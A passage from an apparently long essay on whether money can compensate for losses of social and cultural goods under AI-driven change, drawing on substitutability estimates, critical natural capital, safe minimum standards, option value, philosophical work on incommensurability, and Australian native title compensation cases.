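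Estimates also depend on the method used. Drupp's earlier review of 18 studies found implied elasticities from 0.86 to 7.14. The lowest came from an Italian study of air quality based on people's actual behaviour, while survey studies of air quality elsewhere gave 3 to 5. Drupp reports that the economist Felix Schläpfer suspects the design of such surveys makes rich and poor people's answers too similar. If so, the surveys overstate how easily nature can be replaced.

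Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, were the first to measure the elasticity directly for each person. In an online experiment, Germans chose 30 times how to divide a budget between income and planting forest trees, with the price of trees changing each time. The elasticity is infinite for someone who always puts the whole budget into the cheaper option, and zero for someone who keeps the same mix at every price. Among the 1,428 people with usable choices, the median elasticity was about 0.4, and the middle half of estimates ran from about 0.1 to 1. The results were similar whether the money and trees were real or hypothetical.

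At an elasticity of 1.7, enough money can make up for any loss, whereas at 0.4, with equal weights, no payment makes up for losing more than 37% of the good. The experiment estimates the elasticity without inferring it from income, but it has its own weaknesses. Participants divided small sums between extra trees and extra cash, on top of the forest and income they already had. Some of those who always split the budget evenly may have been following a simple rule for giving to charity, which is little evidence of how they would cope with losing a forest.

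The differences between people are probably the more reliable finding, and they affect how much to pay. Suppose *c* is twice *s* and the weights are equal. A person with an elasticity of 1 values another unit of nature at 2 units of consumption, and a person with an elasticity of one third values it at 8, for an average of 5. If both had an elasticity of 0.5, the midpoint in terms of 1/σ, each would value it at 4. Drupp, Meya and colleagues calculate in *Complementarity Preferences* (slides, January 2026) that allowing for the differences they measured multiplies the average value of nature by 2.3, even after they cut off the most extreme preferences. A uniform payment that suits the typical person would therefore be far too small for some people.

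Some evidence also suggests that elasticities fall as a good becomes scarce, as they do in the model with a minimum. In *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025) estimate elasticities of 1.96 to 2.27 for animal and plant species in general, but 0.88 for critically endangered ones.

Estimates for production are older and more numerous but not much more reliable. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, reviewed studies of how well machines and labour replace energy, materials and land, and gave nine reasons to distrust most of them. Many use national totals, which don't show whether factories saved energy or the country switched to making other things. Many assume the elasticity stayed constant for decades, although one of the better studies, of Canadian metal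 and cement producers, found that some elasticities as much as tripled between the 1960s and the early 2000s. Cohen and colleagues found only two studies reasonably reliable, and turned to engineering evidence instead. Industry has cut its energy use per unit of output by 1 to 1.5% a year, yet its total energy use rose by 79% between 1973 and 2014. They conclude that substitutability may be "low to moderate".

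### From forests to friendship

These numbers don't transfer directly to friendship or political influence, because the methods behind them depend on features of nature that social goods lack. The surveys can isolate the effect of income only if rich and poor people have the same amount of the good. This is roughly true of a national forest, but rich people usually have more political influence than poor people, so comparing their answers would mix up the effect of having more money with the effect of having more influence.

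Units are also a problem. A forest of 200 hectares is twice as large as one of 100, but when a survey scores trust from 0 to 10, nobody knows whether 8 is twice as much trust as 4. Squaring all the scores would keep them in the same order, but a fall from 8 to 4 would become a fall from 64 to 16, a loss of three quarters instead of half. The estimated elasticity would then change even though people's behavior had not.

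Most of the environmental surveys also ask about small, local projects. Drupp, Turk and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people's answers carry over to global changes. That assumption is already questionable for nature, and gradual disempowerment could take away most of people's influence. Answers about small losses are a poor guide to a loss that large, as the bookkeeper's case showed.

Averages also mislead when a category covers very different things. Drupp quotes the economists Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson, who argued that goods with low elasticities come to dominate the total because their share of welfare grows as they become scarce. "Personal ties" covers both a chat with a cashier and a marriage. If most ties are easy to replace and a few are not, the average elasticity may be high even though the few that are hard to replace determine how well off people are.

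Social goods plausibly also become harder to replace as they grow scarce. Someone who loses one of twenty friends can see more of the others, but someone who loses their only friend has no others to see. This is an analogy, though, and there are no estimates here for social goods to compare with those for forests and species.

### New substitutes

An optimist can accept all of this and reply that elasticities change, because technology creates new substitutes. Telephones, for example, let people keep up friendships that would once have needed visits. Baumgärtner and colleagues mention a model by Eli Fenichel and Jinhua Zhao in which a society can invest in knowledge that raises the elasticity. A higher elasticity can greatly reduce the compensation needed. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, no payment makes up for losing half of a social good. At 0.9, slightly more than doubling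 consumption is enough, and at 2, a 67% increase is enough. The substitutes need not be perfect, and better ones could help people more than extra money would. On this view, AI tutors, companions and translators are part of the compensation.

This is a serious reply, and the Canadian figures suggest that elasticities can rise a good deal within a few decades. But technology can also create new dependencies. Cohen and colleagues point out that solar cells reduce the need for fossil fuels but increase the need for silicon, and that batteries need lithium. They also note that new technologies take time to spread, so people may suffer the loss years before the substitute is good enough.

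People may also refuse a substitute that works. Drupp makes this point about nature, and treats people's willingness to substitute as the ultimate limit. An AI companion therefore raises the elasticity of substitution only for someone who accepts it as company. Someone who doesn't may even end up worse off. If her friends are happy with their companions and stop calling, she has less of the social good than before, and no better replacement for it.

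## Stocks that must not fall below a floor

The compensation calculations all depend on an elasticity that nobody has measured for friendship, trust or political influence. Environmental economists lack the same measurement for much of nature, and some of them skip the calculation for the stocks that matter most. They try to identify which stocks are critical and recommend keeping those above a floor, even when running them down would be very profitable.

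### What makes a stock critical

*A Framework for the practical application of the concepts* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) defines critical natural capital as the parts of nature that perform important functions that manufactured capital cannot. A function counts as important if nothing else could provide the same welfare, its loss would be irreversible, and that loss would cause or risk "immoderate losses".

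The ozone layer fits this description. Ozone more than 10 kilometres up blocks much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground. This light causes skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system, and damages crops and ecosystems, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a report by the environmental institute IGSD. People can buy sunscreen, but it doesn't protect crops or ecosystems. Neumayer (1998), in *Preserving natural capital in a world of uncertainty and scarce financial resources*, calls the loss of the layer quasi-irreversible. It would regenerate if people stopped damaging it, but too slowly to be much use to them. The layer is now recovering because countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible. They began while the consequences were still uncertain, according to IGSD's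 *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021).

People thought those chemicals were harmless to the environment until scientists discovered the damage. Neumayer distinguishes this kind of ignorance, where nobody has listed the possible outcomes, from risk, where the odds are known, as in a lottery. He adds that an ecosystem may withstand gradual damage for a long time, then break down quickly after crossing a threshold nobody had located. So the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet is weak evidence that a stock is safe.

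Ekins and colleagues add that people often fail to notice the processes that keep nature working until something damages them. The same could be true of a workplace. For example, a canteen may also be where apprentices learn whom to ask for help, and a firm might discover this only after closing it.

Ekins and colleagues also argue that analysts should start by keeping the stocks separate, so that they can study each one and combine them later if they turn out to be exchangeable. If analysts instead assume from the start that all kinds of wealth are exchangeable and add them up in money, the total can never show whether that assumption was right. This is a good reason for keeping separate accounts, but it does not show that any given stock is irreplaceable. Dietz and Neumayer (2006), in *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA*, concede that nobody can refute either the weak or the strong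 view, since both rest on claims about the distant future.

### Past the point of recovery

Some stocks renew themselves only while there is enough of them. Fish of some species need a dense shoal to breed, and a choral tradition needs enough singers for the young to learn from the old. Let *S* be the size of such a stock, on a scale where 100 is the most that conditions can support, and suppose that each year it changes by

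*Ṡ* = 0.05 · *S* · (*S*/20 − 1) · (1 − *S*/100).

The numbers are invented, but the shape is common in ecology. When the stock is above 20, the first bracket is positive and the stock grows towards 100. Below 20, the bracket is negative and the stock shrinks towards zero, even if nobody takes anything from it.

| Starting level | Change in the first year | Later course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | +0.23 | Reaches 90 after 50 years |
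| 21 | +0.04 | Reaches 90 after 87 years |
| 19 | −0.04 | Falls to 5 after 94 years |
| 15 | −0.16 | Falls to 5 after 49 years |

A society that runs this stock down from 25 to 21 can wait for it to recover, but one that runs it down to 19 will eventually lose all of it. Either society would struggle to tell whether its stock was recovering or collapsing, because the stock rises or falls by only about half a unit in the first ten years, and no survey of trust or neighbourliness is precise enough to detect a change that small.

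Continuing pressure raises the tipping point, from 20 to about 37 if something removes one unit every year. A stock of 30 would then shrink, though it would recover without the pressure. An AI service that steadily draws people away from a shared activity could therefore end a tradition that seemed safely above its threshold.

Paying the people who have suffered the loss does not change *S*. Spending on the stock itself can work if it comes early. When the stock is at 15, a rescue has to add a little over 5 units. Twenty-five years later, the stock has fallen to 10 and a rescue has to add twice as much. Once the last singers have died, there is no one left to hire as a teacher, however large the compensation fund is.

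Many stocks have no such threshold. They decline and recover gradually, so a society can correct its mistakes later. Whether shared knowledge can collapse below a threshold is a question for the discussion of culture.

### The safe minimum standard

In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a safe minimum standard for resources like these, which means keeping them out of what he called the "critical zone", where a decline is no longer economic to reverse. As Ekins and colleagues explain, he wanted society to accept moderate losses, even fairly probable ones, to avoid a small chance of very large ones. In the example, the floor would have to be somewhat above 20, or above 37 if the pressure is going to continue.

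Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, gave the rule the form most economists now use, in which society avoids extinction unless the social cost is unacceptably large. Bishop and Scott, in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*, call this a soft constraint. They quote the economists Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, who complained that ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats trading 90 cents' worth of biodiversity for a dollar's worth of ground beef as a gain. Under the rule, a government could still make that trade, but only after a separate and demanding decision process.

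American law has something similar. The Endangered Species Act originally protected every listed species regardless of cost. *Preservation of Species*, a law journal article, describes how Congress created a high-level committee in 1978 to consider exceptions, after protection of a small fish called the snail darter had held up the Tellico Dam in Tennessee. The committee refused to exempt the dam, but Congress exempted it in 1979. In two case studies of endangered fish in the Colorado and Virgin rivers, Berrens, Brookshire and colleagues (1998) found the Act's legal framework consistent with the safe minimum standard (*Implementing the Safe Minimum Standard Approach*).

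The rule's obvious weakness is the word "unacceptably", which, as Neumayer points out, nobody has defined. He suspects that the rule is popular because everyone can supply their own meaning. He also notes that it doesn't help in choosing which species to save when money is short. The Tellico case suggests that a legislature can also remove a floor when it becomes inconvenient. Someone setting a floor for a social good could reduce these problems, but not eliminate them, by stating beforehand how much society will pay to keep the floor and who may remove it.

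The theory behind the rule is weaker than it first looked. Economists used to justify the rule by saying that society should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard* (Ready and Bishop, 1991) showed that this principle can favour extinction just as easily. Suppose preserving a plant costs $5 million and a disease would cost $100 million. If the plant is a known cure but the disease may not arrive, the worst outcome is a loss of $5 million with the plant and $100 million without it, so the principle favours preserving the plant. But if the disease is already here and the plant may not cure it, the worst outcome is a loss of $105 million with the plant and $100 million without it, so the principle favours letting the plant die out.

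By the same reasoning, a country should go on training doctors who can diagnose without AI, in case the systems fail, but should not support a dying craft in the hope that it proves useful. This reasoning seems too neat, since the principle ignores how likely each outcome is. Bishop and Scott settle for the more modest defence that decision-makers who cannot list the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities, need rules of thumb, and that avoiding irreversible losses is a sensible one.

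### The value of waiting

Another argument for caution holds even if money can make up for every loss. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied what happens when a society can learn more about an asset before deciding whether to destroy it. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the benefit of keeping that choice open until society has learned more.

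Suppose a region can close its village schools and have AI teach the children at home. Closing them saves $50 million this decade and $50 million in the next, in present value. The schools also bring neighbours together, which is worth $20 million this decade. For the next decade, there is a 40% chance that village life will turn out to depend on the schools, so that keeping them is worth $150 million. Otherwise people will meet elsewhere, and keeping them is worth only $10 million. The region will know which by the end of this decade, and a school that has closed cannot reopen. In millions of dollars, the options are worth:

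- **Close now:** 50 + 50 = 100
- **Keep the schools for both decades:** 20 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 10 = 86
- **Wait, then decide:** 20 + 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = 110

A simple cost-benefit analysis favors closing the schools now over keeping them, by $14 million. Waiting is worth $10 million more than closing now, because the region can then decide to keep the schools if they prove valuable. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows how to correct the analysis. Closing now is justified only if its advantage over keeping the schools exceeds the value of being able to wait and learn, which here is 110 − 86, or $24 million.

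Waiting is the best choice only because closing the schools is irreversible and the region expects to learn something that could change its mind. If it will learn nothing in the meantime, waiting has no advantage. If it could reopen the schools for $30 million, closing them now would be worth $128 million and would be the best choice. The region should also close them now if the chance that they prove valuable is below 30%.

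OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit methods, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting to learn more justified extra conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's value right. The chapter also warns that delay can itself do irreversible harm, as when the climate warms while governments wait for better science. Similarly, if a country holds back AI that detects cancer early, the patients who die in the meantime are an irreversible loss.

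Not everyone is able to wait, either. A regional government can postpone closing its schools, but a firm that postpones adopting AI may lose its customers to firms that don't. Kulveit and colleagues describe this competitive pressure. And if a stock is close to its threshold, the region may learn very little from ten years of data.

### A test for social and cultural goods

With small changes, the criteria for nature can pick out critical stocks among the goods that people make together. A stock is critical if the answers to these questions are yes, no and no:

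- Does it do something that people cannot live well without, including things they might notice only once it is gone?
- Could anything else do the same for the people concerned, given how much they stand to lose, and would they accept it?
- If it fell too low, could anyone rebuild it within about twenty years?

The twenty years are arbitrary, but some number is needed. Uncertainty about the threshold affects how much margin to leave above its suspected level. It is not on the list because nearly every case involves it, so including it would make nearly everything critical.

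The answers also depend on how much of the world the question covers. Bishop and Scott cite an estimate by the economists R. David Simpson and Amy Craft that one more species is worth about $33,000 to drug research, even on generous assumptions. The figure is low partly because millions of other species might be just as useful. Similarly, a town with fifty clubs can lose one without much harm, but not all fifty.

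Citizens' power to remove a government that treats them badly clearly passes the test. It protects most of their other goods. A high income cannot replace it, because a government that nobody can remove can stop paying that income. Citizens who lose this power must win it back from the people who benefit from its loss.

Doing accounts by hand fails the test just as clearly. Software does the job at least as well, textbooks explain the method, and learning it takes months rather than decades. The bookkeeper's friendships with her colleagues are a separate good and would need their own test.

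A language with a few thousand speakers is a doubtful case. Losing it would be hard to reverse, since Hebrew is almost the only language that has returned to everyday use after centuries without native speakers. Good recordings, and AI systems trained on them, might make a revival easier. It is less clear whether the language is essential. Its present speakers may well say it is, but their grandchildren could grow up speaking another language and not feel that anything is missing. The compensation formula doesn't resolve this, because it relies on each person's own judgement, and the two generations would judge differently.

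### O'Neill and colleagues on limits for AI

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to applying floors to AI. It argues that advanced AI will probably do more harm if companies develop it in an economy that pursues endless growth. It proposes that society meet several "non-substitutable thresholds" at once instead of maximising anything. It sets these thresholds using the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth whose inner ring marks the minimum that people need and whose outer ring marks the most that the planet can bear.

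Their illustration compares the world in 2022 with an imagined future, which is not a forecast. In that future, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It eases the pressure on land and reduces nutrient pollution, but adds to climate change and water use. They don't add up the scores, so better health does not make up for a loss of cohesion.

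They also offer new evidence about work. Across 417 occupations, estimates from 2013 suggested that the jobs easiest to automate were less satisfying. In the 2023 estimates, that relationship is weaker and may even have reversed, so AI now threatens jobs that people find meaningful, such as teaching and therapy. O'Neill and colleagues would therefore rather fund a job guarantee than a basic income, which they think could leave a "meaning vacuum".

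The weak point is that they assume, without testing, that their social thresholds are non-substitutable. They treat employment as part of the minimum, yet they observe that retired people find purpose in community, care and learning, which suggests that paid work has substitutes. A fall in employment may also be reversible. Employment might therefore not be critical under the test above, although some things people get from it could be.

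Some of their remedies also protect something other than the social minimum. A cap on data centres' energy use would help the climate, but a fairly small amount of computing could still replace most of a country's civil servants. They claim that AI would be safer if people told it to get humanity into the Doughnut, largely because a disaster would then be "harder to imagine", but a system that pursued a crude measure of social cohesion could also do a lot of damage. Their case for separate minimums is stronger than their case for giving up on growth, and a reader can accept the minimums without the rest.

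### The case against floors

People can call almost anything critical. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. A trade association could say the same of losing its members' jobs. Dietz and Neumayer make the list of critical stocks easier to extend by including natural capital that it would be unethical to lose. Requiring a stock to meet all the conditions, and asking its defenders to say where the floor should be and what it would cost, excludes many weak claims. Even so, Ekins and colleagues accept that science can only partly settle which losses are intolerable, and they want whoever decides to say openly who causes the loss and who is harmed by it.

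A more serious objection is that floors cost money that could help the poor. The economist Wilfred Beckerman argued that it was indefensible to spend vast sums on saving every one of several million beetle species while many people lacked clean water and sanitation. Michael Jacobs replied that governments rarely face such a choice. Neumayer, who quotes both, agrees with Jacobs about obscure species but thinks the conflict can still arise, since most of those beetles live in rainforests that poor countries might want to clear. He leaves the decision to democratic politics. In *Preserving natural capital in a world of risk, uncertainty, and ignorance*, from the 2025 edition of his book, Neumayer (2025) still treats biodiversity, the climate and the ozone layer as critical, and still insists on counting the cost of preserving them.

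If AI could double incomes in a poor country, a rule that slowed AI down to protect office friendships would be hard to defend. But a floor under citizens' power to remove their government might slow growth only a little, and poor people need that power at least as much as rich people do. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against many floors, or very high ones, than against any floor at all.

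Beckerman also thought that supporters of sustainability faced a dilemma. In *‘Sustainable Development’* (1994), he argued that the strong version is "morally repugnant" because it overrides every other consideration, while the weak version adds nothing to the ordinary aim of maximising welfare. Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski replied the next year. Herman Daly, an ecological economist, openly took the strong side. He and Jacobs held that natural and man-made capital are complements, as fish and fishing boats are, so that more of one is little use without the other. Beckerman disputed this in *How Would you Like your 'Sustainability,' Sir?* (1995).

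The safe minimum standard avoids the first half of the dilemma because it allows exceptions when keeping to the floor would mean giving up too much. The second half is harder to answer. If planners could measure welfare properly, including the chance of collapse, they would need no separate rule for critical stocks. In practice they can't, so they use a floor as a rough guide. This makes the floor less of a rival to welfare economics than Daly wanted, but it may still be useful.

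Floors might also stop culture from changing. Languages borrow words, crafts die out as new ones appear, and some traditions deserve to end. A government that protected the culture of 1950 would have preserved much that few people now miss. Ekins and colleagues partly answer this objection for nature. They aim to maintain what the stocks do for people, and particular stocks matter only as far as they are needed for that. The cultural equivalent would be to protect people's ability to make a culture and pass it on, while leaving its content to them. This works well for music in general, but it offers little to the last speakers of a language, who may not care that other languages are thriving.

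The philosopher Alan Holland took this difficulty further in the 1990s, arguing that if a stock is kept for what it does for people, anything that does the same for them is an acceptable replacement. Strong sustainability would then differ from weak sustainability only in its more pessimistic view of the available substitutes, and it would stop protecting a forest once a good enough substitute existed. Anyone who wants to protect the forest itself needs a reason other than human welfare. The test above has the same limitation. If AI companions one day gave people everything that friends now give them, and people accepted them, friendship would no longer count as critical under the test. Anyone who would still object to that world must think that friendship matters for more than the welfare it produces.

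## When money is the wrong kind of payment

The compensation formula measures income and goods that people don't buy on a single scale of welfare. Even when no sum is large enough to make up for a loss, the formula counts money towards the same total. Several philosophers reject this approach. Some argue that a payment can fully restore a person's welfare and still be the wrong thing to give her. Others argue that certain goods have no monetary equivalent. The refusal of money by some people seems to support these philosophers, but courts have put a monetary value on the loss of sacred places.

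### The same ends or different ends

In *Theories of compensation* (2010, based on a 1989 article), Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation that economists treat as the same. Means-replacing compensation gives a person another way to pursue the ends she already had, such as a reader for a blind man or an artificial leg for a woman who has lost one. Ends-displacing compensation gives her satisfaction from something else, as when a family sends a grieving widow on a Mediterranean cruise. The widow might in theory end up as happy as before, but her life would be about different things.

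Cash can either replace means or displace ends. It replaces means when the lost thing is for sale, because the owner can buy another. The bookkeeper's $50,000 does this, since it pays for the same mortgage and holidays as her wage did. The extra $20,000 for the loss of her colleagues and her skill displaces ends, since it buys her other kinds of pleasure. The compensation formula simply adds the two amounts together.

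Whether a payment can replace a vocation depends on what the work was for. *Compensating for Climate Change Loss and Damage* (Page and Heyward, 2017) applies Goodin's distinction to climate change and adds an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that a thing can be either a means to an end or a constituent of it, meaning part of what the end consists of. Some Inuit groups in the Arctic hunt caribou for food, and if the herds shrink, shops can supply other food. But the groups also described the hunt, with its skills and knowledge, as part of being Inuit, and food from a shop can't replace that. A nurse's work can be either a means or a constituent. If her end is that patients recover, and an AI-run ward cures more of them, she has lost her wage and a means to that end, but the ward is a better means. If she wants to look after patients herself, her own work is part of her end, so neither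 money nor a better ward can replace it.

Page and Heyward suggest listening to how people explain a thing's importance to find out whether they value it for its own sake or as a means. Someone who regards a piece of land as sacred will tell stories about it, while someone who uses it as a means will talk about what it yields. The same method could work for jobs, though it favours people who talk well, and anyone hoping for a larger payment has a reason to embellish.

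Goodin gives two reasons why a forced change of goals matters even if the person ends up equally well off. The first is that a life has some unity, which the change breaks. The second is that people are entitled to choose their own goals. He imagines that someone sells your house without asking you, for an excellent price that you would have accepted. You can still complain, because you never agreed. The second reason seems better. Many people change course in middle age and are glad of it, so a break in a life's unity is not always a loss, but they would still object if a stranger made the change for them.

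Goodin allows, however, that a government may have other good reasons for a policy even if it cannot properly compensate the victims. If AI cures diseases, for example, it may be worth having even though some people lose their vocations. Its defenders would then have to justify it by the cures, because money would not properly compensate those people.

Goodin draws two practical rules from this: prevent the loss of irreplaceable things, and otherwise supply the closest substitute. Existing policy often follows the second rule. In a survey he cites of 18 British schemes for people with injuries or illnesses, only four or five paid anything for suffering or lost abilities. The rest covered lost earnings and extra costs. The public seems to favor this approach too. According to Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, people would often rather have a harm reduced than be paid for it, and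 they may be less willing than planners assume to accept a gain in one natural resource for the loss of another.

Some substitutes have to be collective. Goodin points out that a ramp, unlike damages, gets a man in a wheelchair into the council chamber where he used to attend meetings. Similarly, in a town whose offices have closed, a shared workshop might help people more than the same money paid to them separately, because nobody can buy a group of regular colleagues alone.

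Ordinary economics can explain one of Goodin's examples without two kinds of compensation, so the example proves less than he thinks. A woman might pay $5,000 to cut her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which implies she values a healthy breast at $100,000. Yet she might sensibly refuse to insure it for that sum, because the money would not restore it. Insurance makes sense when it moves money to a situation where she needs it more, and apart from the medical bills, losing a breast does not make an extra dollar more useful to her.

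### Goods that resist a price

Everyday choices seem to show that friendship and money can be compared. If a woman moves away from close friends for a job that pays $20,000 a year more, an economist would infer that having those friends nearby was worth less than $20,000 a year to her.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle the choice. If a student thought life as a cellist and life as a lawyer were exactly equally good, an extra $500 a year for the lawyer would decide the choice, but for most people it would not.

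This means there may be no single sum that solves the compensation formula. The bookkeeper might be certain that $55,000 leaves her worse off and that $120,000 leaves her better off, but be unable to say for the sums in between. A generous payer could still give her $120,000, so this sort of incommensurability makes compensation imprecise but not impossible. Goodin also objects that the idea of incommensurability makes hard choices look easy. In a famous example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Resistance. If neither choice were better, he might as well toss a coin.

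Raz also claims, more boldly, that refusing to put a price on a friend is part of what friendship is. He answers the case of the woman who moves by pointing out that people will leave a husband or wife for a month to earn money, but would be indignant if a stranger offered them the same money simply to stay away. The absence and the sum are the same in both cases, so the wage cannot be the price of the company. This seems right, but the woman still judged that her life would go better with the new job, and the salary counted in that judgement. Money and company can therefore both affect how well off she is, even if nobody could decently offer her one for the other.

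Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) starts from the different ways people value things. They use a tool, love a child, respect a colleague and admire a painting, and a market price suits only the things they use. Pricing a friendship, she argues, treats it as a tool and so degrades it. Anderson would also doubt what the move reveals. A father who takes a dangerous job for higher pay may be acting out of duty to his children, in which case economists can learn little from his wage about how he values his own life. The woman may similarly have parents to support. This is a good reason to distrust prices inferred from behaviour, but it is less clear that pricing something always degrades it. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that many Americans in the early nineteenth century thought life insurance was sacrilegious, and that their descendants came to see it as something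 a loving father buys.

Michael Walzer argues in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should be distributed by different rules. Medical care should go to people who need it and prizes to people who merit them, and money should not buy either. He lists exchanges that a society blocks, including the sale of votes, verdicts and exemptions from military service. During the American Civil War, a man could buy his way out of the Union draft for $300, which caused severe resentment. Walzer would not object to the case of the woman who moves, because money may properly influence jobs and homes, but he would object to a payment in return for political influence.

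A society can ban the sale of something and still award damages for its loss. In *Ashby v White* (1703), an English voter won damages from officials who had turned him away from the poll. This did not amount to selling his vote, partly because he could expect to vote in the next election. Giving people a permanent income in place of influence would be much closer to a sale. Walzer's boundaries also depend on what a society thinks its goods mean, which could change as AI takes over more roles.

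Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach handles the example best, because it allows for such trades. Nussbaum lists ten things that everyone should be able to do or be, including living with others, playing, and taking part in political choices. Each has its own minimum, and a government cannot make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. These minimums resemble the floors that ecologists want for critical stocks, except that Nussbaum derives them from human dignity instead of the risk of collapse. The woman who moves stays above the minimum, because she can make new friends, telephone the old ones or go back. Someone with no chance of friendship falls below it, and extra income does not change that. It is hard to say where each minimum lies, and Nussbaum leaves much of that to each country's courts and politics.

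The example has weaknesses that don't depend on any of these theories. The woman chose to go, she could return, and the city she left still had its offices and cafés. If AI emptied the offices in every city, residents would not have chosen the change, and they would have no city like the old one to return to.

### Offers that backfire

In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents near a proposed nuclear waste site in central Switzerland whether they would accept it, and 50.8% said yes. When the interviewers asked again, adding that parliament had decided to pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum, the share fell to 24.6%. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that in a second survey, of 206 residents, the share fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The offers ranged from roughly $2,000 to $6,500 per person a year, and their size made no clear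 difference. When the interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that the money had crowded out a sense of civic duty. Before payment was offered, residents could see the site as a burden that somebody had to carry for the country. The offer turned it into a deal, and many thought it was a poor one. But the same people answered both questions within minutes, in a survey rather than a vote.

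Later studies found different effects. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) reports a large randomised experiment in Germany. Payments to the community did not change whether people accepted a new line, and payments to individuals made them less willing to accept one. Crowding out is one possible explanation. Another is that an offer of money may alert residents to harms they had not thought of. *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that combined payments with a local referendum, and concludes that this package might overcome local opposition to a waste site. Perhaps residents resent a payment less when they can vote on the whole bargain, though the studies also differ in other ways.

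Switzerland still planned to offer payments after voters in the canton rejected the original site in 1995 and again in 2002. The search moved north, and the Swiss Federal Council reports that those responsible for the waste have budgeted about 800 million francs for the host region and are gradually paying it into a fund. A sense of civic duty also remains. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, a survey for the organisation planning the new site, found that 84% agreed it was only fair to store Swiss waste in Switzerland.

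Offering money does not always backfire, and when it does, the reason may have nothing to do with the size of the loss. Hospital staff might accept AI on their wards because patients do better, then grow suspicious when management offers them a bonus for agreeing. Management would learn something about its offer from that reaction, but very little about what the staff stood to lose.

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. All opposed compromise on matters such as land, Jerusalem or the refugees' right to return. Some were also absolutists, meaning they ruled out a trade however much their people would gain. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

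Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one of the experiments with settlers, the versions were:

- **Bare deal:** Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and there are two states.
- **Deal with money:** The United States also pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **Deal with a symbolic concession:** The Palestinians also give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

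As economists would expect, participants who were not absolutists opposed the deal less when it came with a material benefit. The same benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. A symbolic concession, by contrast, roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and cut intense support for a violent response among absolutist settlers to about a quarter. The concessions did not make people think peace was any more likely to work, so they must have mattered for some other reason.

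These results fit Anderson's view that an offer can treat a thing in the wrong way, but as Ginges and colleagues acknowledge, they do not show that sacred things have infinite value. Some psychologists call such values "pseudosacred" because people in laboratory studies find ways to compromise once the stakes are high enough. The sums offered here were also modest. A billion dollars a year came to about $140 for each Israeli, too little to show what a life-changing sum would do. One of the added benefits that backfired was peace and prosperity, not money. Atran has since written, for the Library of Social Science (2018), that his team found the backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, but findings from independent teams would be stronger evidence.

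### What courts have charged for cultural loss

Australian judges have had to put a figure on this kind of loss. Native title is the right of Indigenous Australians to land under their own laws and customs, and a federal statute entitles them to compensation when a government impairs that right. The leading case, the High Court of Australia's *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019), concerned 53 acts by the Northern Territory that affected the native title of the Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples around the town of Timber Creek.

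The High Court assessed economic and cultural loss separately. For economic loss it awarded half the land's market value, because the groups had not held exclusive rights. For cultural loss it upheld the trial judge's award of A$1.3 million. To set such an award, a judge must first work out what relationship the people have with their country and then put a money value on the spiritual hurt, for which there is no formula. The court described the result as a "social judgment" about what Australians would now consider fair. It compared the land to a painting, because a few holes in a painting spoil more than the canvas they remove. The total award fell on each appeal, from A$3.3 million to A$2.9 million and then to about A$2.5 million, but no judge changed the A$1.3 million, as the Northern Land Council stresses in *NLC welcomes High Court judgment of native title compensation at Timber Creek*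 (2019).

Two much larger awards followed in 2026. One concerned the McArthur River mine in the Northern Territory. The other, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)* (2026), concerned iron ore mines that Fortescue had run on Yindjibarndi land since 2012 without the people's agreement. The Yindjibarndi asked for A$1 billion for cultural loss, and the state and Fortescue proposed A$5 million to A$10 million. Dawn's *Australian firm to pay compensation for Indigenous land damage* (2026) reported that Justice Burley awarded A$150 million.

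| Case | Area affected | Cultural award | Award per square kilometre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timber Creek | 1.27 km² | A$1.3 million | A$1.02 million |
| McArthur River | 130.7 km² | A$60 million, less A$6 million for an earlier agreement | A$0.46 million before the deduction |
| Yindjibarndi | 563 km² | A$150 million | A$0.27 million |

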